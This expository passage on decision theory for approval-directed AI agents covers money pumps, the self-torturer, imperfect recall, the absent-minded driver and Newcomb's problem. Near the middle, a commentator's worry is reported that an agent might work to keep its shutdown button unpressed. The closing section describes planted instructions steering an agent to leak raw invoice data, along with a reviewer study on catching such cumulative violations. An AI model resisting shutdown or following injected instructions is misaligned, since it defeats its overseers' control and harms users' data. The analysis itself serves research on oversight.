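Backward induction is weak here because Hugh has to predict his choices in contexts he could reach only by making a mistake, and after one mistake he might expect another. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem with a different series of offers. In a version with laptops, the dealer first offers to leave Hugh alone with C for $1. If Hugh refuses, the dealer offers to swap C for A for free. If he refuses again, the dealer offers to swap C for B, also for free. Accepting any offer ends the series.

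Hugh would accept B at the end, because he prefers it to C. So at the second offer he is choosing between A and B, and he would take A. This means that at the first offer he is choosing between A and keeping C for a dollar. He prefers C even at that price, so he pays for a laptop he already owns. He never has to trust himself after a mistake, because every choice he predicts would end the series. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which the victim pays more than $1,000,000 at the start, if small changes in wealth don't affect the cycle.

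Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz is less sure, because an attitude can have good grounds and still be exploitable. Suppose someone has good reason to expect that brainwashing next week will make her too sceptical about some claim. She should now give the claim more credence than she expects to give it afterwards, even though this lets a bookmaker sell her bets that lose money overall. Hugh's preferences between laptops also have understandable grounds. Whether or not those preferences are irrational, Arthur has to act on them, and Hugh can lose money just as surely with foresight as without it.

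### The self-torturer

A cycle can hurt Hugh even if nobody is trying to exploit him. Quinn (1990) invented the best-known example in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with 1,001 settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Once a week he can try all the settings, after which he returns to the one he was on and decides whether to move up by one. Each move pays $10,000, but he can never permanently move back down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the higher one and the money. If he follows this preference every week, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to escape it.

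If Hugh wore the device and Arthur turned the dial whenever Hugh approved, Hugh would endorse each of a thousand steps but reject the result. Foresight wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the offer is open for exactly 1,000 weeks. Hugh will move up in the last week, so moving up in any earlier week raises his final setting by exactly one, which he always prefers. The persistent dealer case has the same structure, with lost dollars in place of the electric shock.

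Foresight helps if a refusal ends the offers, but it can make the stopping point depend on something irrelevant, such as the dial's maximum setting. In a crude version of Hugh's preferences, he prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 300 apart and the lower one otherwise. From any setting above 700, he would go on to 1,000. At 700 he would stop, because going on would take him 300 settings higher. Knowing this, he would also stop at 400, because going on would take him to 700, and at 100 for the same reason. Starting from 0, he therefore moves up to 100 and stops there with $1 million. If the dial went up to 1,100, he would stop at 200 by the same reasoning, even though he never wants to go anywhere near the top.

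Quinn thought most people were like the self-torturer in some way, since one more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't visibly change anyone's figure, but many bites do. University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies the puzzle to climate policy. A small rise in British aviation tax could close a regional airport and put people out of work while barely affecting the climate. Judged alone, many such policies seem to do more harm than good, but a country that rejects each of them does nothing about the climate.

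### Is one of the steps a mistake?

If the pain and the money can each be given a numerical value that adds up over the steps, and the whole series is bad, then the added pain must outweigh the money in at least one step. This would resolve the puzzle, since Hugh's mistake would be to treat a tiny harm as no harm.

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested that he could find such harms by repeatedly describing what he feels at each setting during a trial period. If he says "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% of the time at the next, that is evidence that the second setting hurts slightly more on average, so at some point another $10,000 will no longer be worth it.

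Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that Hugh may care only about how he feels now, and not about how often he would use a certain word. They also describe a case with no hidden harm, in which each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, someone who smokes 20 a day for forty years has about a 95% chance of getting cancer. Every cigarette offers the same pleasure for the same risk, so on the standard theory a smoker with stable preferences should smoke all of them or none. But it seems sensible to smoke a few and then stop. Such a smoker is limiting their total risk, which they couldn't do by rating each cigarette separately, just as Hugh couldn't do it by rating each shortcut to his meeting separately.

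Tenenbaum and Raffman think the puzzle comes from goals that have no exact point of success. Writing a book takes many hours, but skipping any one minute of work would make no difference. On many afternoons the writer would rather read one more newspaper article, and on any one of them she could do so and still finish the book, but if she did so every time, she would never finish it. So a person can act irrationally over a long period without doing anything irrational at any moment in it, which Tenenbaum and Raffman call *top-down irrationality*. The self-torturer has two vague goals, a life relatively free of pain and enough money, and turning the dial a thousand times is a mistake only because it ruins the first.

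This explains why the same step can be right by itself and wrong as part of a habit. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has mild back pain and gets a single offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He should surely accept. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who at each step remembers no earlier ones and expects no later ones. He seems reasonable at every step, up to the highest setting. An overseer who approves requests one at a time, with no record of earlier approvals, is in much the same position.

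Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that most cases of vague goals may only be instances of an ancient paradox about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing all of them does. Elson argues that vague goals give us no better reason to revise the theory of rational choice than heaps give us to revise logic. This may be right about the theory, but it doesn't help Hugh much, who still has to decide where to stop.

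Chrisoula Andreou thinks the problem arises because the self-torturer's preferences only compare options with each other, while people also judge each option on its own, as good, poor or terrible. In *Choosing Well* (2023), she holds that a rational person should not end up in a worse category than she could have reached. No single turn of the dial clearly takes Hugh from "good" to "merely okay", so this standard has to apply to the series as a whole. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, agrees about judging the series but doubts that the extra judgments are necessary. If Hugh is allowed to consider all 1,001 results together, his preferences may already contain enough information to exclude the terrible ones. Thoma's method applies directly to ranking whole policies, and a later part of this section tests it on the dial.

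### Abraham at the foot of the mountain

Hugh's verdicts can also fail to form a ranking because some are missing. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The usual test is to improve one slightly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Kay finds a six-day beach holiday with her children neither better nor worse than a two-month painting course. If the two were equally good, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course, but it doesn't.

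John Broome used the story of Abraham to show how such gaps can lead to a loss. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, so Abraham may set out. At the foot of the mountain he faces the same two values, so he may turn back. Each choice is permissible, but making both damages Isaac's trust for nothing, which is definitely worse than never setting out.

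Unlike the laptop owner's preferences, Abraham's don't compel him to do any of this. Whether he may set out depends on what he assumes he will do next. Setting out is permissible if he will go through with the sacrifice, but not if he will turn back, because staying at home would save Isaac and keep his trust. The loss happens when Abraham sets out assuming he will make the sacrifice and then turns back. Ties don't cause such a loss under the conditions that Colaço Carr and colleagues set, but gaps can. Arthur can therefore lose something by tossing a coin between actions that are merely permissible, but not between actions that are exactly equal.

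In a less dramatic case, Arthur could pay a non-refundable deposit on a painting course for Kay and then book the beach holiday. She would not object to either action when it came up, but she would have lost the deposit.

### Plans, permissions and a rule about the past

Bratman's answer to both problems is to adopt a plan and keep to it unless something is wrong with it. Abraham then either stays at home or goes through with the sacrifice. The self-torturer decides in advance to stop at setting 25, say, and stops there. At 25 he would prefer to go one setting further, but under Bratman's no-regret condition he should not. If he abandons this plan, he has little reason to expect he will keep to another, so he would go all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

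Tenenbaum and Raffman question that prediction. They see no reason why a rational person, who knows that 1,000 is unacceptable, couldn't go on to 26 and stop there. She would have more money and feel no different, so it is hard to call this irrational. White (2017) points out that plan-based solutions have to explain both what makes a plan reasonable and why nobody should revise it later, and finds them incomplete. The proposal is therefore open to doubt as an account of human rationality. It looks better as a design for Arthur, since software that goes past 25 for a reason that applies equally at 26 will go past 26 too. But Hugh still has to pick the number, and nothing in his preferences favours 25 over 26.

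Tenenbaum and Raffman prefer a solution that doesn't require a plan. On their view, a vague goal permits a person, at many moments, to do something other than what she would most like to do just then, but it also requires her to use this permission often enough. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web stops in time to finish it, without calculating the last second at which she can safely stop. The same permission lets the self-torturer stop at 25, 26, or any other point that leaves him with acceptable amounts of money and pain.

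They accept that no stopping point is best, and that instrumental reasoning may not settle what to do when vague goals conflict. People may be able to cope with that, but it gives an approval-directed agent no usable instruction. Turning the dial is always the top-rated action, so Arthur never uses the permission to stop. Someone would have to tell him how often to use it, and he would then be following a plan.

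In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gives a more exact remedy for preferences with gaps. Roughly, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. At the foot of the mountain, turning back completes a plan that was worse than staying at home, so the rule excludes it. Going on completes a plan that was not worse than any other. Since Abraham doesn't prefer turning back to going on, the rule settles the choice without ever making him act against a preference.

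Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another that was available, as long as it knows its options in advance and its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. It also extends to risky choices, although for naive agents the chance of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The result doesn't cover the laptops or the dial, because those preferences are cyclic. And if Arthur discovers new options as he goes, he may learn that he could have reached a better one by choosing differently earlier, though complete preferences wouldn't protect him from that either.

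A drawback of the rule is that it requires Abraham to sacrifice Isaac once he has set out. The only thing wrong with turning back is that it would have been better to do so earlier, and many people would find this a poor reason to go on. Keeping to a plan has the same drawback if the plan was to obey. The protection against waste comes from denying Abraham the freedom that his incomplete preferences seemed to give him.

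John Wentworth raised a related objection in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen's work was partly a response to Elliott Thornley, who proposes that AI agents should lack preferences about when people shut them down, so that they have no reason to interfere. Wentworth suggested that an agent using Petersen's rule would pick one acceptable plan at the start and then behave as if it had complete preferences. If the plan involved the shutdown button staying unpressed, the agent might work to keep it that way. Petersen answered that carrying out one of several permissible plans doesn't show a preference for it, since the agent might pick another if it faced the same choice again. Thornley's proposal also includes other requirements meant to prevent interference. Petersen's reply is fair as an account of what the agent prefers, but Hugh would also want to know how hard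 it will be to change Arthur's course partway through a plan.

### Choosing between whole policies

All these remedies require Hugh to look beyond the current step, which raises the question of whether he should simply rank whole policies. With a persistent dealer, his policies lead to four results: C for nothing, B for $1, A for $2, and C for $3. The last is clearly a bad choice, because he could have the same laptop for nothing.

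Thoma shows how to exclude C for $3 using preferences alone. One option *covers* another if Hugh prefers it and it also beats everything the other beats. The rule is to choose only options that nothing covers. C for $3 beats only A for $2, and C for nothing beats both, so C for nothing covers C for $3. Nothing covers any of the other three results. But Hugh still prefers B for $1 to C for nothing, A for $2 to B for $1, and C for nothing to A for $2. So whichever policy Arthur follows, Hugh would have preferred another.

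Even this limited protection lasts only if Arthur keeps to the policy. If he applies the rule afresh on each call, then after two trades C for nothing is no longer available, so nothing covers C for $3. Hugh prefers C for $3 to A for $2, so Arthur makes the third trade. Gustafsson makes the same point about naive agents that use the rule. Ranking whole policies prevents the loss only when combined with some form of resolute choice.

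On the dial, the rule still permits many disastrous settings. Under the crude preferences described above, Hugh prefers the higher of two settings unless they are 300 or more apart. Setting 0 then covers every setting from 599 up, and nothing covers any setting from 0 to 598. The rule therefore excludes the agonising top of the dial but still permits 500, even though Hugh would rather have stayed at 0 with no money.

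Thoma expects that Hugh will consider the permitted settings good unless his preferences and his appraisals are badly mismatched. The crude example gives some reason to doubt this. Setting 500 is permitted because it beats some settings, such as 300, that lower ones like 100 don't beat. This is because Hugh accepts small rises in pain but not large ones, which is also what creates the puzzle. If he also judged 500 to be bad and 100 to be good, Andreou's standard would exclude 500, so the extra appraisals may rule out settings that his preferences alone permit. However, real preferences wouldn't change abruptly at a gap of exactly 300, and less crude ones might exclude more settings.

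### Two agents and a judge

Christiano's proposal in *Optimizing with comparisons* doesn't require Hugh's verdicts to form a ranking. Two agents each propose an action, and Hugh says which he prefers and, optionally, how strongly. One agent receives the result of this comparison as its reward, and the other receives its negative. An agent trained this way learns to propose actions that its opponent can't easily beat.

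If Hugh has a favourite, both agents end up proposing it. If he is choosing once between the laptops A, B and C, with no fees, the game is rock, paper, scissors. A proposal scores 1 if Hugh prefers it to the other agent's, −1 if he prefers the other agent's, and 0 if the two are the same. An agent that proposed A more often than the others would lose on average to an opponent that always proposed C. In the only *equilibrium*, where neither agent can do better by changing what it does, both propose each laptop a third of the time. Against such an opponent, any proposal wins, loses and draws equally often, so its average score is 0.

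Strength of preference changes the proportions. Suppose Hugh's preference for C over A has a weight of 2, while the other two preferences still have a weight of 1. The equilibrium is then to propose B half the time and A and C a quarter each. B's share rises because only A beats B, and Hugh's stronger preference for C over A makes A riskier to propose.

In equilibrium, Hugh doesn't on average prefer any fixed alternative to what the agent proposes. This rules out options that are plainly worse than another. If one agent could also propose C for $3, that proposal would lose to C and B and beat only A, for an average of −1/3, so the agent would never make it. But the guarantee applies only to the agent's mixture of proposals. Whichever laptop Hugh ends up with, there is another he would have preferred.

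The guarantee also covers only the choice that the agents are competing over. Suppose they compete each time the persistent dealer calls. Hugh can trade or refuse, and he prefers the result of trading, so both agents propose trading every time, and he ends up paying $3 to get C back. On the dial, they propose moving up every week until he reaches 1,000. Neither agent could have done better at any step, so the guarantee holds throughout but doesn't prevent these outcomes.

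Offering more options at each step doesn't prevent cycling. Suppose that every week Hugh can keep his laptop or swap it for either of the other two, and that a swap costs $1, too little to affect his preferences. The agents again propose each laptop a third of the time, so Arthur makes a swap in two weeks out of three. In a year Hugh spends about $35 on swaps among the same three laptops.

If the agents instead propose whole policies, and Arthur carries out the one he draws, then with the persistent dealer he makes no trades, one trade or two trades, each with probability one third. He never makes three, so Hugh never pays to get his own laptop back. In Abraham's case, if incommensurable options count as a tie, any mixture that sometimes proposed setting out and turning back would lose on average to always staying at home. Neither agent therefore proposes setting out and turning back, though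 the game can still select the sacrifice.

The result for the dial is much worse. Under the crude preferences, with every verdict weighted equally, each setting from 0 to 598 beats 299 of the others in that range and loses to 299. The agents therefore propose stopping at each of these settings equally often. Arthur's draw earns Hugh $2.99 million on average, but about half the time it leaves him at 300 or above, where he would give back all the money to be at 0. Verdicts that reflected how much he hates severe pain would change these odds, but to give such verdicts Hugh would have to compare complete courses of action rather than single steps.

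## Contexts that cannot see one another

Two copies of Arthur are booking train tickets, one for Hugh and one for his sister, who want to spend a weekend together. Each copy can choose Lyon or Rome, and neither can find out what the other has booked. Hugh values the possible results like this:

| | Sister to Lyon | Sister to Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh to Lyon | 6 | 0 |
| Hugh to Rome | 0 | 10 |

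Hugh ranks Rome-Rome first, but suppose both copies are set to book Lyon. Changing either Hugh's ticket or his sister's alone lowers the value from 6 to 0. Hugh therefore approves Lyon in both contexts, and each time he is right about what the other copy will do. His preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, and they never change. If ten people had to end up in the same city, changing nine of the tickets at once would still spoil the weekend, because one person would be left in Lyon.

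The one-deviation principle doesn't help him, because it assumes the agent knows what it has already done. If the copy that books second can see the first ticket, backward induction leads to Rome-Rome. The second copy books Rome after a ticket to Rome and Lyon after a ticket to Lyon, so the first copy is choosing between 10 for Rome and 6 for Lyon. Always booking Lyon then fails the test in the context where the first ticket is to Rome. A second copy that can't see the first ticket has no separate context for a ticket to Rome, so it must make the same choice whichever city the first copy booked.

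Neither the order of the bookings nor the number of agents matters. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an example with the same structure in which one person moves twice and forgets the first move, a case of *imperfect recall*.

Hugh's expectations also tend to confirm themselves. If he thinks the other copy will book Rome with probability q, a ticket to Rome is worth 10q and a ticket to Lyon is worth 6(1 − q), so he approves Rome only if q is above 3/8. If he starts out fairly sure that the other copy will book Lyon, he approves Lyon, and both copies book it.

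### Teams with a common goal

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied problems like this under the name *team theory*. Members of a team want the same thing but control different actions and have different information. Each member follows a rule that turns what she knows into an action. A plan is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve it by changing only her own rule, and *team-optimal* if no joint change can improve it. Lyon-Lyon is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal.

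In 1962 Radner published conditions under which the two agree. Apart from some technical requirements, it is enough that the team is *static*, meaning that nobody's action affects what anyone else sees, and that the cost the team wants to minimise is a smooth, convex function of all the members' actions together. Convex means that the cost of a plan halfway between two others is never more than the average of their costs.

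To see why this works, suppose another plan has a lower loss than the present one, and everyone's action shifts slightly towards it. Because the loss is convex, it starts to fall at once. Because it is smooth, its initial rate of fall is the sum of the rates at which it would fall if each member shifted alone. At least one of these rates must be positive, so at least one member could have lowered the loss by shifting alone.

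Suppose one copy of Arthur sets the temperature x in Hugh's study and another sets the temperature y in the hall. Hugh wants the study at 20 degrees and the hall to match it, so the penalty is (x − 20)² + (x − y)². With both rooms at 16, the hall's copy has no reason to change y, but the study's copy would raise x to 18. The hall's copy would then raise y to 18, the study's copy would raise x to 19, and both temperatures would approach 20.

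Smoothness also matters. If the cost is how many degrees the colder room is below 20, it is convex but has a kink wherever the rooms are at the same temperature. When both are at 16, warming either room alone does not reduce the cost.

The train-ticket example fails the condition because there is no option between Lyon and Rome. Letting each copy book Rome with probability p creates intermediate options, but the value, 10p² + 6(1 − p)², falls from 6 at p = 0 to 3.75 at p = 3/8 before rising to 10 at p = 1, so small changes that each improve the value can't lead from Lyon to Rome.

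Team theory and imperfect recall are closely related. Battigalli (1997) notes in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated a pair of bridge partners as a single forgetful player. Battigalli's main example can be retold with a coin. A player can take 3 and stop, or continue with 2. If she continues, she sees the result of a fair coin flip, then either leaves with the 2 or bets it on naming the result. By the time she has to name it, she has forgotten it. She ends up with 5 if she correctly names heads, 6 if she correctly names tails, and nothing if she is wrong.

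The best plan is to leave after heads, stake the money after tails and say "tails", which is worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4. The reverse plan, which stakes the money after heads and says "heads", is worth 3.5, but no single change improves it either. Battigalli proves that a best plan always passes a test of this kind, but some worse plans pass too.

After heads, a player following the best plan might wish she could stake the money and say "heads" for 5. Battigalli finds it hard to make sense of this as a change of plan, because her later self would take the stake as a sign that the coin had landed tails. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that someone who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer at the front may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the gunners but still able to order them to fire. If the player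 could leave herself a note of what to say, she would stake the money every time and get 5.5 on average. Whoever builds the copies of Arthur decides what notes they can leave each other, and a one-word note would be enough for the train tickets.

### Contexts that look alike

An agent with limited memory must treat some contexts as the same. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe such an agent by what it retains from each history, such as the last few observations and the actions between them. When the overseer's preferences meet the conditions of their main theorem, the agent can still follow an optimal policy if and only if all attainable contexts of the same length that look alike to it share at least one best action.

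An optimal policy picks one of the best actions in every attainable context. An agent that can't tell several contexts apart must act the same way in all of them, so its policy can be optimal only if that action is among the best in each. Conversely, if every group of indistinguishable contexts has a best action in common, a policy that always picks such an action is optimal.

Lookalike contexts can agree in pairs even when no single action is best in all of them. Suppose the best ways to travel are train or bus in one context, bus or taxi in a second, and taxi or train in a third. Any two of these contexts share a best option, but no option is best in all three.

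An optimal policy has to be best from every attainable context. Here that means booking Lyon after Lyon and Rome after Rome, which the copy that books the second ticket can't do because it can't see what the first copy booked. A policy of booking Rome both times still earns 10, the most possible from the start. It would go wrong only if the first copy had already booked Lyon.

Checking for shared best actions requires knowing the best actions in every context. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore offer a second condition, which is stricter than necessary but easier to check. It requires that contexts that look alike give the same probabilities for the agent's next observation and update its memory in the same way. It also requires that Hugh's preferences depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state of its memory, though he may give some points in time more weight than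 others.

### The absent-minded driver

When an agent can't tell contexts apart and no single action is best in all of them, it can't take the best action in each, but choosing at random may help. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads to his home, worth 4. If he passes both exits, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

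If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each exit. He reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and it is worth 4/3.

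Now he comes to an exit and reconsiders. Under his plan he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. He considers a new value of p for this exit and any still to come. If he is at the first exit, the new plan is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. On average he expects

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

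The expected payoff he calculates at an exit is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 at the planned p = 2/3. The plan he made in the bar now looks wrong, even though his wishes haven't changed and he always knew he would come to an exit. If he switches to p = 1/3 at every exit, the expected payoff of the whole trip falls from 4/3 to 1.

The driver would revise the new plan too. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 is at the first exit with probability 0.75, and by the same calculation should then continue with probability 1/2. The only plan the driver would not revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

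The problem comes from the 0.4 probability of being at the second exit. That probability depends on how often the driver continues at the first exit, but the calculation leaves it at 0.4 while trying a new rate of continuing everywhere else.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that the example contains any inconsistency. On their account, a driver at an exit decides only what to do at that exit. He takes his behaviour at the other one as given, though he knows that the same reasoning applies there. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. His two options are then worth:

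- Exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue now: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Since neither is better, he has no reason to depart from his plan. No other plan is stable in this way. If he continues with probability q at the other exit, exiting now is worth 4q/(1 + q) and continuing now is worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q), so continuing is better when q is below 2/3 and exiting is better when q is above 2/3.

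This resolves the paradox better for a driver than for an approval-directed agent. If Hugh rated exiting and continuing at each exit, he would give both 1.6. Under the conditions of Colaço Carr and colleagues, Arthur could break such ties however he liked. But here, always exiting gets 0, always continuing gets 1 and tossing a fair coin gets 1.25, so Arthur needs the exact odds, which he can't get from the ratings. If he can't randomise at all, every policy fails the test, because exiting looks better (2 against 1) when he always continues, and continuing looks better (4 against 0) when he always exits.

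Hugh's ratings would also overstate how well the plan works. On average, nine trips under the best plan end three times in the disastrous area, twice at home and four times at the motel, for an average of 4/3 per trip. But the six trips that end at home or the motel pass two exits each, so Hugh is asked fifteen times, and his ratings average 1.6.

Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that judging only the present act is the one correct approach. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would make a driver regard a change of action as a single event when he will face identical circumstances later. The question has more force if the driver is a program, since the same code runs at both exits. But they consider it obvious that the driver should commit to the plan that is best when judged from the bar. A program can do this with only the number 2/3 and a random draw at each exit, without estimating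 which exit it has reached.

Judging only the present act is also a weak test when there is more than one player. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the test to such games and find it particularly suitable for organisations whose agents share a goal but can't coordinate. In one of their games, an absent-minded driver flees a policeman, who can wait at the first exit or on the highway. A camera at the second exit catches anyone who leaves there. Suppose the driver always exits and the policeman waits at the first exit. She gets caught, but continuing only once wouldn't help, because she would then leave at the second exit. She could escape by continuing twice, but the test doesn't consider that option.

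### The value of a plan as a polynomial

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why an AI agent might lack perfect memory. A driving assistant that takes over after a serious human error has to judge the driver's ability, but privacy rules may forbid it to store anything about the driver. The same program may run on thousands of phones that are out of contact for a day. Someone may also run an agent in a simulation to see whether they can trust it, and the real agent will not know what happened there.

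For any agent like this, the value of a plan from the start is a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, as 4p − 3p² was for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues use this to match three standards for a plan to three kinds of point on the polynomial:

- The plan is the best one from the start. This is the highest point of all.
- The agent can't gain by changing its rule for one group of lookalike contexts, in all of them at once, while keeping its other rules. This point is the highest that can be reached by varying one block of probabilities.
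- The agent can't gain by changing a single act on a single occasion. This is a *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point*, where no small permitted change has an upward slope.

The second standard goes with *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent treats its choice as evidence of what it does in other contexts that look the same. The third goes with *causal decision theory*, in which an agent considers only what its present act causes. Each theory also has its own way of assigning probabilities. The causal agent counts visits, which gives a probability of 0.6 for being at the first exit. The evidential agent counts complete trips. Since every trip reaches an exit, being at one doesn't change the odds of where the trip will end, so the agent maximises 4p − 3p² again. Both agents endorse 2/3. The troublesome 1/3 comes from mixing the two approaches, by counting visits while changing the action at more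 than one exit.

A plan that meets the first standard also meets the second, and one that meets the second also meets the third. The reverse isn't true, as an example from Tewolde and colleagues shows. An agent chooses L, C or R in one group of lookalike contexts and X or Y in another. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities of L, R, X and Y, its plan is worth 5lrx + ry.

| Plan | Value | Survives a change of one act | Survives a change of one rule | Best from the start |
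|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| R and Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R with equal chance, and X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first plan earns nothing, but a single L or a single R wouldn't earn anything either, because the payoff of 5 requires both.

The standards also give different results for the train tickets. If both copies of Arthur run the same code on the same input, they share one rule, and changing it changes both tickets. Lyon-Lyon then meets the third standard but fails the second, because switching the rule to Rome raises the value from 6 to 10. If the copies can tell whose ticket they are booking, they have two separate rules and Lyon-Lyon meets both standards, so a little extra information can make the trap harder to escape.

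Imperfect recall makes it difficult to find a good plan by any of these standards. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether some plan reaches a given value is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that have no known fast method. Tewolde and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about computation, approximating the best value to any desired accuracy is also hard, even if the tree is three steps deep and all of the agent's contexts look alike.

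Plans that meet only the third standard are easier to find, because an algorithm can search for them by repeatedly making small changes that improve the plan. For many familiar problems, including the driver's, finding an approximate one is complete for the complexity class CLS (continuous local search). Computer scientists don't expect a fast method for every problem in this class, but they don't think these problems are as hard as NP-hard ones. Checking one act at a time may therefore be the most an overseer can do with the computing power available. Deciding whether any plan that passes this check reaches a given value is again NP-hard.

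### What the overseer sees before rating

A predictor that studies Arthur in advance can tie his choice to an event he can neither see nor affect. In *Newcomb's problem*, Arthur can take one or both of two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected him to take only that box, and nothing if it expected him to take both. The predictor is right 90% of the time and has already filled the boxes. As in the toxin puzzle, the money depends on what kind of agent Arthur is.

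An evidential agent takes only the second box, because it expects $900,000 from doing so and $101,000 from taking both. A causal agent takes both, because this adds $1,000 whatever the second box contains.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks which of these an approval-directed agent will do. Hugh uses a decision theory to work out the expected value of an action, and Arthur uses one to work out which action has the highest expected rating. If the two theories differ, the outcome depends on what Hugh observes before he rates the action.

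Suppose first that Hugh sees the money. Under either theory, he then rates Arthur by the amount, so Arthur's expected rating equals the amount he expects to get. Arthur's choice therefore depends on his own theory.

Suppose somebody secretly invests the money for Hugh, who learns only which boxes Arthur took. If Hugh follows evidential decision theory, he rates taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. If he follows causal decision theory, he rates taking both 1,000 higher than taking one. Hugh's rating now depends only on what Arthur does, so if Arthur knows how Hugh rates, he will do what Hugh's theory recommends, whichever theory he follows himself.

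| | Hugh sees the money | Hugh sees only the act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Arthur, evidential Hugh | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential Arthur, causal Hugh | One box | Both boxes |

A causal Hugh who sees only that Arthur took one box still believes that the box is probably full, because causal and evidential decision theory both treat a past act as evidence. If he rates Arthur by how much he thinks Arthur got, he gives the same ratings as an evidential Hugh, and Arthur takes one box. To make Arthur take both boxes, he must use a formula that he thinks gives the wrong amount.

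Oesterheld advises an overseer who wants to keep such judgments for himself to rate each action before making any new observations of the world. This makes the ratings less accurate, which may slow down an agent that learns from them. Oesterheld recommends that an overseer who looks at both the action and some of its results make sure his theory agrees with the agent's.

The analysis assumes that Hugh knows everything Arthur knows, and it covers only a single decision. That decision could be the choice of a whole policy, but Oesterheld leaves aside cases like the driver's, where choosing a policy and choosing each action can lead to different behaviour.

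## People approving an agent's actions one by one or by standing rules

What an overseer sees before giving a verdict also matters in everyday work. Suppose Hugh asks Arthur to reconcile some supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Someone has planted misleading instructions in a document Arthur reads, so Arthur copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks Hugh for permission to send it to the auditor. The request looks acceptable because Arthur is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary, but if Hugh approves it, he breaks his own rule that the auditor should receive only summary totals.

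*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) defines a *cumulative authorization failure* as an action that the user permits on its own but that completes a course of action the user has forbidden. A reviewer can see a *local* violation, such as sending money to a forbidden recipient, in the request itself, but has to connect the request with earlier steps to recognise a cumulative violation.

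### Four ways to ask for approval

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review 12 requests each, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests violated the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- The first gave a short description of the action.
- The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order.
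- The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them into a consequence. In the invoice case, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. It left the reviewer to judge whether this broke the rule.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
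|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The overall fall in unsafe approvals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect of the last step is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the combined consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so there may be no benefit. These reviewers also showed slightly better understanding, but that difference may not be real either. They decided about five seconds faster, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

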